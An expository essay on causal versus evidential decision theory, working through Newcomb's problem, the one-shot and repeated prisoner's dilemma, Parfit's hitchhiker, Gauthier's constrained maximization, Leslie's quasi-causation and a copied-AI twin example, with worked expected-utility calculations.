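# Causal and acausal consequences in decision theory: does correlation between agents add a reason of its own?

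## What counts as a consequence of a choice?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from each option. In most versions, the agent weighs how good each possible result of an option would be by how likely it is, then takes the option with the best average. Decision theorists disagree about what "how likely" should mean when a choice is a sign of something it does not help cause.

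Causal decision theory judges an act by what one can expect it to cause. Evidential decision theory judges an act by how good one can expect the world to be, given that one does the act. The two views agree about most choices. They can disagree when another agent decides in the same way as oneself, or when a predictor has already forecast one's choice and acted on the forecast. One's choice is then evidence about the other agent's behaviour but has no effect on it. Some philosophers think that this evidence can be a reason to cooperate. They sometimes speak of acausal consequences, meaning outcomes that an act does not cause but that count for or against it because the two are correlated or logically linked. "Correlated" here means only that the agent believes one choice is more likely given another, whatever explains the link.

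### Acts, states and outcomes

Acts are the options open to the agent. States are the ways the world might be that bear on the result, and an outcome is what a given act leads to in a given state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates these terms with the choice of whether to take an umbrella. Someone who takes it stays dry but has to carry it, whether or not it rains. Someone who leaves it at home gets wet if it rains, and otherwise stays dry with nothing to carry.

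An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent values it, and an act's expected utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. Suppose that staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 6, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10. If the chance of rain is one half, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 6 and leaving it has an expected utility of 5.

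Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so the probability of rain is the same whether or not you carry one. Often, though, the probability differs between acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. This is a dominance argument, which concludes that an act is best because it does better whatever the other facts are. It goes wrong here because studying makes passing more likely. The probability of a state therefore has to be able to vary with the act, and the two theories disagree about which kind of variation to count.

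### The two formulas

The obvious candidate is ordinary conditional probability. P(S | A), the probability of state S given act A, is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of A. Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory uses it, and it corrects the student's reasoning because he is more likely to pass given that he studies.

It also picks up connections that have nothing to do with influence. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads on the next toss becomes more probable, though the first toss does not affect the second. Robert Stalnaker therefore proposed, in a letter of 1972, replacing the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional: how likely it is that if the agent were to do A, then S would obtain. The usual abbreviation is P(A > S). Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed the proposal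 and gave the two resulting quantities separate names, V for value and U for utility:

```
Evidential:  V(A) = sum over states S of  P(S | A) × u(A and S)
Causal:      U(A) = sum over states S of  P(A > S) × u(A and S)
```

In both lines, u is the agent's utility for an outcome, and only the weights differ. V measures how welcome it would be to learn that one had done A, while U measures how well A would bring about what one wants. Gibbard and Harper held that U is the genuine expected utility and that a rational agent maximises it.

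When an act has no influence on a state, P(A > S) equals P(S), so the act does not affect the state's weight. This depends on reading the conditional in a way that rules out backtracking, which is reasoning from a supposed act back to its likely antecedents. People do backtrack in ordinary speech, as in "if I had got up at six, I would have gone to bed at ten". *Two-boxing is irrational*, which takes the opposite side from Gibbard and Harper, uses that example to question their account of ordinary English, but grants that they may stipulate a conditional that does not allow backtracking.

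A causal graph expresses the same idea without relying on English wording. Each variable is a node, and each direct causal influence is an arrow. Low air pressure, for example, has one arrow to the barometer's needle and another to the storm. Seeing the needle fall is evidence of a storm, but pushing it down by hand is not. We represent the push by deleting every arrow into the needle, setting the needle to "low", and recomputing only the variables downstream of it. Everything else, including the storm, keeps the probability it had before. Computer scientists write the storm's probability after the push as P(storm | do(needle low)). A causal decision theorist can treat every act A as an intervention of this kind, weighting each state S by P(S | do(A)).

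David Lewis gave another formulation of causal decision theory, which builds the causal information into the states themselves. His states are "dependency hypotheses", each a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend, or fail to depend, on what the agent now does. The agent weights each hypothesis by its unconditional probability. These versions agree in ordinary cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but there is some disagreement about how closely "what would happen" matches "what the act would cause". Brian Hedden wants to rename the theory counterfactual decision theory, and J. Dimitri Gallow thinks the change unnecessary. In *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, Dorst argues that followers of Gibbard and Harper must either accept a theory much closer to evidential decision theory than it looks, or stop explaining causal decision theory through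 counterfactuals.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case for separating V from U is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows these rules and knows that Nozick's predictor has often been right about other people in this situation. As far as the agent knows, the predictor has never been wrong about the agent's own choices.

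| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be 99% accurate, whichever choice the agent makes, and let utility go by dollars. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) sets out the evidential sums:

```
V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0         = $990,000
V(both)    = 0.99 × $1,000     + 0.01 × $1,001,000 =  $11,000
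```

For the causal calculation, let q be the agent's probability that the million is already in the box. The choice cannot alter this, so q is the weight for both acts:

```
U(one box) = q × $1,000,000
U(both)    = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000
```

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more for every value of q. Dominance gives the same result, since the second row of the table is better than the first in every column. *Timeless Decision Theory*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, limits the dominance principle to cases where the choice cannot causally affect the state, a condition that the student with the exam overlooked. An evidential theorist will say that this condition is too weak, because the states must also be probabilistically independent of the act, and in Newcomb's problem they are not.

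The causal formula gives the same verdict when the table divides up the possibilities differently. Suppose the columns are "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong", so that neither act dominates. The probability that the forecast would be right is q if the agent took one box and 1 − q if the agent took both. Putting those weights into the new table gives the same two sums and the same $1,000 difference between them.

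The evidential verdict, however, depends on the predictor's accuracy, p. V(one box) is $1,000,000 × p and V(both) is $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × p, so the two are equal when p is 0.5005.

| Accuracy | V(one box) | V(both) | U(both) − U(one box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 | $1,000 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 | $1,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000 |
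| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A predictor only slightly more accurate than a coin flip is enough to make an evidential theorist leave the $1,000. The threshold is that low because the sure prize is only a thousandth of the uncertain one. If the opaque box might hold $2,000 instead of a million, the predictor would need to be more than 75% accurate. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis (1979) argued more generally that the predictor need not be highly reliable, since the two conceptions of rationality still conflict when the agent thinks the predictor is quite poor.

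Theorists disagree even when the predictor is infallible. Some hold that the choice is then simply between a million and a thousand. Howard Sobel answers that an agent who takes one box and finds the million would still have done better by taking both. One-boxers argue that they are the ones who end up rich, and two-boxers respond that the set-up rewards irrationality. According to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of the professional philosophers in a 2020 survey chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

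Whether the million is a consequence of taking one box depends on how "consequence" is defined. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the consequences of an act as the act itself and everything it causes, which excludes the million. But the entry also suggests what these things have in common: they all happen if you do the act rather than an alternative. This description could include the million, which is almost certainly there if you take one box and almost certainly not there if you take both. It includes the million on a looser reading of "if", but not on a non-backtracking one. Readers of *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* (orthonormal, 2011), a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about this. One objected that "acausal consequence" looks like an oxymoron, and another offered the one-boxer's million as a plain example of one.

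### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

Predictors of Nozick's sort are not to be found, but a much more familiar situation has the same structure. In the prisoner's dilemma two players, out of contact with each other, each choose to cooperate or to defect. "One-shot" means that they play once and have no later dealings. With the row player's payoff first, the numbers are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
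|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are utilities, so they already include any concern each player has for the other. Both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. But whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, getting 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. If q is the probability that the other cooperates, the causal value of cooperating is 3q and that of defecting is 4q + 1, so defecting is always better by q + 1.

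The evidential calculation gives the same answer as long as a player regards the two choices as independent. It can give the opposite answer if he thinks the other player is much more likely to cooperate given that he cooperates himself. The extreme case is two players who are psychological twins.

Lewis thought the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem were "one and the same problem". Suppose each player is offered $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other turns down the thousand. Taking the thousand is defecting. Each player's four possible results are $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and nothing, which rank in the same order as the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other player's choice can replace the prediction in Newcomb's problem because a person who thinks as you do is already some guide to what you will do. Lewis favored defecting, and explained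 that he called it "ratting" because he considered it rational.

### Four views of the disputed reason

Suppose someone cooperates with a like-minded stranger and gives the likeness as her reason. John Leslie (1991) would accept it as a reason distinct from any causal one. He imagines a universe in two matching halves, with a double of himself in the other half who does whatever he does. If he wants a bird killed there, he need only throw a stone at the corresponding bird here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and says that, though not true causation, it is "just as good" for ensuring that things get done. Evidential decision theorists such as Arif Ahmed also hold that the correlation counts, but they don't need a special relation to explain why. For them, P(S | A) is the right weight in every decision, and causal influence matters only through the correlations it produces. Functional decision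 theory says that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Its defenders appeal instead to a logical connection between the two choices.

A second opinion is that the reason is sound but misdescribed. On this view, the cooperator is responding to indirect causal effects, which reach the outcome through intermediate steps such as other people's observations or her own later habits. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (online 2022) may be the closest match in the academic literature on Newcomb's problem. It treats the problem as a prisoner's dilemma and applies a result from game theory, that a player should take one box if the game will repeat indefinitely and both if it is played only once. On this diagnosis, one-boxers have a good strategy for the repeated game but are playing the one-off version. Causal decision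 theorists can make a similar concession about character. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may agree that it is rational, before the prediction is made, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the disposition will cause a favourable forecast, and still hold that the act of taking one box is irrational after the prediction has been made.

Lewis, Stalnaker, and Gibbard and Harper recognise no reason to take one box in the one-off case. They hold that a good decision aims at a good outcome, not at evidence of one. Cooperating with a twin would be welcome evidence that the twin is cooperating, but it would not cause the twin to cooperate. Their view is hard to distinguish from the indirect causal view when the game is played only once, because both then favour defection. The two sides disagree about everyday cases, where one explains the cooperator's reason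 and the other may think she is confused about what her reason is.

One could also think the difference is verbal. If "consequence" can mean either what an act causes or what goes with it, the two parties may be describing the same facts in different vocabularies. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) argues for a modest subjectivism about causation, on which understanding what causation is requires attention to an agent's standpoint. This could be used to support the verbal view, though Price need not hold that view himself. If he is right about causation, someone who finds it rational to act for the sake of the million might not be misusing the word "cause" when she says that her choice secures it. Dorst's claim that the counterfactual formula is close to the evidential one could be used similarly.

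The verbal view cannot be right about the whole dispute, because V and U rank the acts differently and a person facing the boxes has to choose between them. The view has some plausibility for people who already agree on what to do. If one one-boxer speaks of causing the million and another of ensuring it, they may well disagree only about which word to use.

### Removing the causal routes

One test separates some of these views. It takes a case in which an agent seems to have a reason to cooperate and changes it so that the act cannot affect the other agent's behaviour, or the later rewards for cooperating, by any path, while the correlation stays as strong as it was. The question is then whether the reason remains.

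The paths to remove are mostly ordinary. The other player may see the choice and respond to it. The two may meet again, or a third party may hear what happened. Cooperating today may make the agent more inclined to cooperate next week, when doing so will benefit the agent. On a causal graph, each of these is a chain of arrows leading out of the act. Once they are removed, the act is connected to what the other player does only through the act's own causes, such as a shared upbringing or a shared way of reasoning. In the two formulas, P(A > S) then equals P(S) for every act, but P(S | A) still differs between acts, and any reason that remains must come from that difference.

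If the reason disappears once the indirect causal routes are removed, it was an indirect causal reason. If it seems to remain, the indirect causal view has failed to explain it, and the disagreement is between Leslie, who thinks the correlation gives the agent a reason to act, and Lewis, who thinks it gives her only good news. Removing the routes cannot settle that disagreement, but it ensures that the two are arguing about the same thing.

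The test is easy to misapply. Two traders might behave alike only because each fears the other's retaliation. Removing the retaliation would then remove the correlation too, so the altered case could not be used to judge what correlation is worth. Intuitions carry the opposite risk. People learn to cooperate in a world where others notice and remember, and they may still feel they ought to cooperate in an example which stipulates that nobody will. A feeling that remains after every causal route is removed is therefore weaker evidence than an argument that still holds. Newcomb's problem, as people usually tell it, removes only some of the causal routes. The choice comes too late to affect the forecast, but the story does not rule out a second round with the same predictor, or onlookers who will deal with the player afterwards.

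## How much do reputation, habit and commitment explain?

Much cooperation that looks like sacrifice has ordinary causal benefits for the person who cooperates. A shopkeeper who refunds an unhappy customer loses the price of the goods, but she may keep the customer and win over the customer's friends. If every good reason for cooperating worked like this, correlation between agents would not add a reason of its own.

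The later benefits needn't be large. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player gains at most 2 by defecting. If cooperating indirectly causes benefits worth more than 2, it is therefore the better choice whatever the other player does. Most people who will spend years among people who know them could expect that much.

### How a costly act can pay

Cooperating can change what other people expect of the agent. People who see or hear that she kept a bargain have some evidence that she will keep the next one, and they may offer her work or credit they would otherwise have withheld. Her partner may respond more directly, by cooperating next time only if she cooperated this time. Both effects depend on somebody finding out what she did.

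Habit can matter even when nobody finds out. Suppose one secret defection makes her 2 percentage points more likely to defect in each of her next 60 dealings, and she loses an average of 2 units each time she does, because people often notice. Her expected loss is 60 × 0.02 × 2 = 2.4 units, which is more than the secret defection could have gained her. It is hard to know whether a single act ever shifts a habit this much. Someone who defects only when she is certain of secrecy may only be forming a habit of caution.

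A commitment brings its benefit before the cooperative act. If an agent has signed a contract with a penalty clause, the other side deals with her because she signed. When the time comes to do her part, she may gain nothing from it except avoiding the penalty. If her commitment was only a resolution or a trait of character, there may be no penalty, and it is then unclear what causal reason she has to go through with it.

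### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists have worked out exactly how later partners' responses can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose two players expect to play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no fixed last round. Each multiplies the next round's payoff by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, the following round's by δ², and so on. A player might discount because she is impatient or because the game might stop. In the second case, δ is the probability that each round is followed by another.

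Let both players follow a policy called the grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. Against such a player, the two main options are worth:

```
Cooperate throughout:     3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ...  =  3 / (1 − δ)
Defect from now on:       5 + δ + δ² + ...    =  5 + δ / (1 − δ)
```

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. A defector gains 2 in the present round, by getting 5 instead of 3, and loses 2 in every later round, by getting 1 instead of 3. At δ = 0.5 the later rounds together count as much as the present one. At δ = 0.8 cooperating yields a discounted total of 15 and defecting yields 9, while at δ = 0.2 the totals are 3.75 and 5.25. If δ is the chance of another round, then at the threshold the game is expected to last only two rounds, counting the present one.

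The threat is credible because defecting is the best reply to someone who is going to defect forever. The calculation gives no weight to correlation itself. The players' later choices are correlated only because each player responds to what the other has done, so causal and evidential decision theorists can use the same calculation.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, each does best to defect in every round too, however patient they are. Cooperation is also harder to sustain when both players know which round is last. Defection in that round can't be punished later, so both defect. Both can foresee this, so the threat of defection in the last round deters neither from defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

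Secrecy weakens the threat of punishment. If a defection is discovered with probability d, the expected punishment shrinks in proportion, and the discount factor must be at least 1 / (1 + d) for the threat to deter defection. That minimum is 0.8 when one defection in four is discovered and about 0.91 when one in ten is. If defections are never discovered, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

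### Parfit's hitchhiker

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) adapts a story from Hume so that these future benefits are absent. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's a week later, and each would do better if they harvested together. But the farmer is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, where she is unlikely to meet anyone from the area again, and she is indifferent to her neighbour. Once he has helped her, helping him would only make her worse off. He can see this, so he doesn't help, and they both harvest alone.

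The philosopher Derek Parfit invented a case with the same structure and higher stakes, known as Parfit's hitchhiker. In the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000.

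Count death as zero, and assume that the driver is equally good at recognising true promises and false ones. While the traveller is still in the desert, her prospects depend on what she is going to do later:

```
She will pay on arrival:       0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000)  =  $989,010
She will not pay on arrival:   0.01 × $1,000,000             =   $10,000
```

The ability to bind herself is therefore worth up to $979,010 to her, and a causal reasoner would use it. For example, she might sign a document that forfeits $5,000 of her savings unless she pays the driver. In the city she would then choose between losing $1,000 and losing $5,000, so she would pay. She would have causal reasons both to sign and to pay.

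Now suppose that she had no way to bind herself, and that the driver made one of her rare mistakes and rescued her anyway. Paying can't help to cause a rescue that has already happened, so a causal reasoner keeps the money. One might expect an evidential reasoner to pay, since travellers who pay are much more likely to have been rescued. But she knows that she is in the city. Her probability of having been rescued is 1 whether she pays or not, so the two theories give the same values:

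```
V(pay)    = U(pay)    =   $999,000
V(refuse) = U(refuse) = $1,000,000
```

In Newcomb's problem the choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box because the agent can't see inside it. The rescued traveller already knows that the driver rescued her, so paying gives her no new evidence about that. Causal and evidential reasoners can both foresee in the desert that they would refuse to pay once rescued, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them there. Yudkowsky and Soares still think she should pay, because the driver's prediction depends on the output of her decision procedure.

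Many people feel that the traveller ought to pay, but it is hard to say how much weight to give this feeling. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this case with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes are transparent and the agent can see that both are full. Leaving the $1,000 has the same structure as paying the driver, yet the most common view is that one should take both boxes. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to presentation deserve little trust, and mention that the hitchhiker case has moral overtones. If the feeling is mostly gratitude to someone who saved a life, it has little to do with prediction, and a careful statement of the case would include it in the payoffs.

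### Does a useful disposition make the act rational?

A defender of the causal account might say that the benefits of being trustworthy justify trustworthy acts, even those that bring no benefit of their own. Gauthier developed this idea. According to McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (2009), Gauthier holds that it can be rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of choosing whatever maximises one's own utility. People with and without this disposition may behave alike in a long repeated game, but they differ in a last round that everyone can foresee, or in a bargain with a neighbour they will never meet again.

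Gauthier bases his 1994 argument on what it takes to give a sincere assurance. The departing farmer would gain by assuring her neighbour that she will return his help, if he is a good judge of sincerity and she is a poor liar. To be sincere she must intend to return it, and she can't intend this while believing that she will have sufficient reason not to. Having some reason to help him isn't enough if she expects to have a better reason not to. Nor can she plan to treat the reason for helping as stronger now and weaker at harvest time, because she would already know how she was going to weigh it then.

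Gauthier concludes that she should judge whole courses of action instead of single acts. The best course she can choose is to give the assurance and then honour it. She would do even better if she gave it sincerely and then broke it, which could happen, but she can't choose that in advance as one plan.

Gauthier rejects the objection that the farmer is already doing as well as a rational person can and that people who value keeping their word for its own sake are simply better placed. In his view, being rational doesn't limit what a person can do in the way that being a bad liar does. A rational person can do anything that she would do if she had sufficient reason. But he admits that because people deliberate at different times, no account of reasons can ensure that acting on them will always make one's life go as well as possible.

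Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. He imagines two people on a desert island, neither of whom can deceive the other. One has a bomb and keeps threatening to set it off to make the other his slave. The victim's only way to stay free is to become someone who ignores threats, since it is pointless to threaten such a person. He succeeds, but the bomber, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless the victim gives him a coconut. If the victim acts on his new disposition and refuses, he will die to keep a coconut.

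Gauthier once accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational, but later revised his view to avoid this conclusion. Parfit distinguishes three conditions under which Gauthier might call it rational to act on a disposition. The table shows what each would imply for the islander, and for a hitchhiker who made herself trustworthy in the desert but could still bring herself to break her word.

| Condition for acting on the disposition | Islander | Rescued hitchhiker |
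|---|---|---|
| The agent had good reason to expect that acquiring it would make life go better | Ignores the threat and dies | Pays |
| The agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made life go better | Gives up the coconut, unless the disposition saved his life earlier | Pays |
| The agent has reason to believe that having it is making life go better now | Gives up the coconut | Keeps the money, unless paying will help her later |

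Only the last condition avoids the islander's pointless death in every version of the story, and that condition no longer supports keeping all promises. As Parfit points out, trustworthiness benefits people while they are negotiating an agreement. It may not benefit them when the time comes to keep the agreement, unless they are then negotiating another one. If someone could break a promise quickly and secretly, she would do better to lose her trustworthiness just long enough to break it.

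Gauthier also argued, in writing about nuclear deterrence, that one can't consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. David Lewis disagreed: he thought it could be rational to intend to retaliate and still irrational to retaliate. Parfit sides with Lewis. On his view, a useful policy requires the intention or disposition, and the harmful acts that follow are unwelcome side effects. In another of his examples, a man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that a robber's threats can't influence him. While insane, the man burns his own manuscripts. The robber already knows what the drug does, so burning them achieves nothing. It is hard to believe that burning them was rational merely because the insanity was useful.

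I think Parfit is right about this, but his view has a drawback. Someone who agrees with him, and knows that she will act accordingly, may need a penalty clause or hypnosis to get what a person who believed Gauthier could get just by making up her mind. Parfit accepts this, and replies that a belief isn't true just because it would be useful to hold it. The causal benefits of trustworthiness explain why a sensible person would want to be someone who pays, but they don't give her a reason to pay once she is at the cash machine.

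### Why a commitment has to come first

A causal reasoner who expected many problems of this kind might prefer to change how she makes decisions in general, instead of binding herself each time. But she would have causal reason to change only how she responds to predictions made after the change.

Suppose an agent can rewrite her decision procedure on Tuesday and will face Newcomb's problem on Thursday, with a predictor who is 99% accurate. If the predictor will study her on Wednesday, committing to one box raises her chance of finding the million from 1% to 99%. If the predictor studied her on Monday and filled the box then, committing to one box only loses her $1,000. Even if the predictor foresaw on Monday that she would rewrite herself, the rewriting did not cause the forecast, so a causal reasoner gives it no credit for the million. By causal standards, her best rule is to take one box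 when the prediction came after Tuesday's change and both boxes when it came before.

The same goes for other agents who think as she does. If someone will copy her on Wednesday, the copy will inherit any rule she adopts on Tuesday, so she has a causal reason to adopt one on which she and the copy cooperate. She has no such reason with a psychological twin who has lived apart from her for years, because adopting the rule won't affect what the twin does.

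Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a defect in causal decision theory. A causal reasoner would, if she could, stop using the theory for future problems but keep using it for problems already under way. They note that some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept this and hold that such inconsistency over time is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares would reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that one's best theory endorses. They also argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to do something, it should be rational to behave predictably as though one had, without the foresight and expense that binding takes. Parfit rejects a similar inference in Gauthier, from the value of a commitment to the rationality of the later act. Anyone convinced by the island example will want a further argument for this inference.

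Both sides agree that if someone cooperates only with copies and predictors influenced by her commitment, her reasons may be entirely causal. They also agree that the commitment can't justify her cooperating with a twin who separated from her long before she made it.

### The next room and the next universe

Stuart Armstrong makes a related distinction in *“Fully” acausal trade*. Acausal trade is a deal between agents who can't affect each other, and he calls it "fully" acausal when their futures never interact. A common example is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself, which writers sometimes put in the next room and sometimes in another universe. Armstrong thinks the difference matters because you will meet the copy in the next room after you have both decided. He says that a simple way he had proposed to break acausal trade works for copies in different universes but fails for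 copies in adjoining rooms.

One reader replied that the reasons to cooperate in the next-room case come mostly from real future interactions, and so mostly aren't acausal. To see when this could be true, suppose that a copy who cooperated will meet you afterwards and, if you defected, withhold help worth L. If you reason causally and give the copy probability q of cooperating, you gain q + 1 by defecting but can expect to lose qL afterwards, so you should cooperate if L is greater than 1 + 1/q. This threshold is 2 if you are certain the copy will cooperate, 3 if q is one half, and 11 if q is one tenth. Two copies who had to share a flat and a bank account would probably have enough at stake, as long as they began with some trust in each other.

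Another reader thought that the phenomenon was exactly the same in both cases and only the circumstances differed, though he called this a minor quibble about terminology. The two replies are compatible. The copies reason alike wherever they are, but when the copy is in the next room, the agent also has a causal reason that may be strong enough by itself. A copy in another universe can't respond to her, but her neighbours may still hear what she did, and her choice may still strengthen her habits.

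## What is left when every causal route is closed?

Closing these last causal routes requires a more carefully built example. The usual starting point is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, which Lewis credits to Nozick.

### From the predictor to the twin

The prisoner's dilemma has no forecaster, but Lewis gets to it from Newcomb's problem by removing details that he thinks make no difference. The forecast can come before, during or after the choice, as long as the player can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a forecast, provided the player's million depends on the outcome of some process from which one could forecast the choice. The best such process is simulation, which means building a replica of the player, giving it the same choice and seeing whether it takes the thousand. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus. But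 the easiest one to find is another person facing the same choice, which is what each prisoner is to the other.

Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, discusses the objection that this argument overlooks differences in what the players of the two games know. A Newcomb player who has watched the predictor succeed a thousand times has good evidence of a connection, while a prisoner may know very little about her partner. The difficulty goes away if each player knows that the other is an exact copy.

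The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an AI system that wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of it, moves the copy far away, and gives both systems exactly the same inputs, which show a simulated room with a whiteboard and some markers. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. Both run the same deterministic program, so they always make the same choice. If one system wants a word to appear on the distant whiteboard, it only has to write that word on its own whiteboard. If someone offered it $10 million to make the two boards differ, it would fail. Tossing a coin wouldn't help, because a simulated coin would land the same way in both rooms.

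Distance closes only some of the causal routes. The others need extra stipulations, which are easy to add:

| Causal route | What closes it |
|---|---|
| The twin sees the choice and responds | No signal can reach the twin before it chooses |
| The two deal with each other later | They never meet or communicate again |
| Other people hear about the choice | Nobody learns what either system did |
| The choice strengthens a habit | Afterwards, an automatic process restores each system to its earlier state, leaving only the money |
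| An earlier commitment shaped both choices | Neither system considered such a problem before the copying |

Closing the causal routes does not weaken the correlation, which comes from the shared program and the matching inputs. A causal reasoner will still take the thousand. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that its twin will send the million, it values taking the thousand at $11,000 and sending the million at $10,000. An evidential reasoner sends the million, because it expects $1,000,000 if it sends and $1,000 if it takes. Reputation, habit and commitment cannot explain why it should send.

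### Leslie's mirror universe

Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagines discovering that his universe has two matching halves. Crossing a plain, he comes to what looks like a gigantic mirror. He pushes his hand against it and feels flesh instead of glass. He is touching the hand of his double, a perfect replica of him except that left and right are reversed. The universe must be deterministic, or the double could not have moved exactly as he did. This doesn't trouble him, since he has never thought determinism incompatible with freedom.

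He now seems to have twice the power he thought he had. He can get his double to kick, wave or clap by doing these things himself. When he throws a stone at a bird, a second stone flies at a second bird. But Leslie denies that he throws two stones, because the double's hand accelerates the second one. Similarly, when he sees a snake creeping up on his double, he is afraid of the snake that must be creeping up on him, not the one he sees. Each of them runs because of his own fear.

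He can still make it certain, by throwing, that the double will throw. He insists that this is more than having evidence that the double will throw. By "quasi-causing" he means that if he were to throw, the double would throw too. The example is less tidy than the one with the software twins, because light passes between the two halves and the two men can bump into each other. Each can therefore affect the other in some ways, but neither man's throw causes the other's.

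Unlike ordinary causation, quasi-causation runs in both directions. A throw kills a bird, but the bird's death doesn't cause the throw. Leslie and his double are replicas of each other, so each quasi-causes the other to throw. Each can say that his throw ensured two deaths, but only two birds die in total, so one can't add up the deaths each man ensured as separate effects.

Quasi-causation can also run backwards in time. In Leslie's version of Newcomb's problem, he has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing as randomly as he could at the last moment, and a Professor Laplace has predicted him correctly every time. Laplace might be using a computer model of Leslie and his surroundings that runs faster than Leslie does, so that the model chooses before he does. Leslie's choice then quasi-causes the model's earlier choice, and the professor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty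 according to what the model chose. Only the link between Leslie and the model runs backwards, and the rest is ordinary causation. If Leslie takes both boxes, the model had already taken both, so nothing in the past changes.

Leslie thinks quasi-causation comes in degrees and that nearly all real examples are imperfect. Suppose his computer replica matches his choices only 92% of the time because its power supply is irregular. He thinks he would still have a strong reason to take its likely choice into account, and that it would make no difference if the errors came from a crude model instead.

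Matching behaviour isn't always enough for quasi-causation. If one person swallows twenty aspirins hoping for a cure and another swallows twenty hoping to die, neither quasi-causes the other to do it, because their matching acts don't come from similar natures. Leslie also denies that an act can quasi-cause the shared factor behind it. If a gene leads identical twins to smoke and also gives them a disease, one twin's smoking may quasi-cause the other's smoking, but not the other's disease. This limit is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with his explanation of the mirror universe. In a deterministic world, if he were to throw a stone that he doesn't actually throw, the earlier conditions would presumably have been different too. The conditional that links his throw to his double's seems to link it to those conditions as well, so he needs a further reason to say that he quasi-causes the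 double's throw but not the earlier conditions.

### How alike must the players be?

With imperfect replicas, an evidential theorist has to know how likely the players are to match. Let m be the probability that the other player does what you do, whichever option you choose. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier:

```
V(cooperate) = m × 3 + (1 − m) × 0  =  3m
V(defect)    = m × 1 + (1 − m) × 5  =  5 − 4m
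```

Cooperating has the higher value when 3m > 5 − 4m, or m > 5/7 (about 71.4%). Two players who match only two times in three should defect even under evidential decision theory.

Leslie's own prisoner's dilemma is much more favourable to cooperation. He faces a computer replica of himself on a screen that looks like a mirror, with buttons marked CONFESS and DON'T. If both confess, he gets a thousand minutes of freedom from prison. If neither does, he gets a million. If only he confesses, he gets both amounts, and if only the replica confesses, he gets nothing.

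These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem in minutes instead of dollars, so the threshold is again 50.05%. Leslie says he could have good grounds for not confessing even if an imitator made mistakes 8%, 35% or 49% of the time. This is true for his payoffs, but the right choice in the other game can be different at the same error rates.

| Chance of matching | V(cooperate) | V(defect) | V(don't), in minutes | V(confess), in minutes |
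|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.53 | 2.96 | 510,000 | 491,000 |
| 65% | 1.95 | 2.40 | 650,000 | 351,000 |
| 92% | 2.76 | 1.32 | 920,000 | 81,000 |
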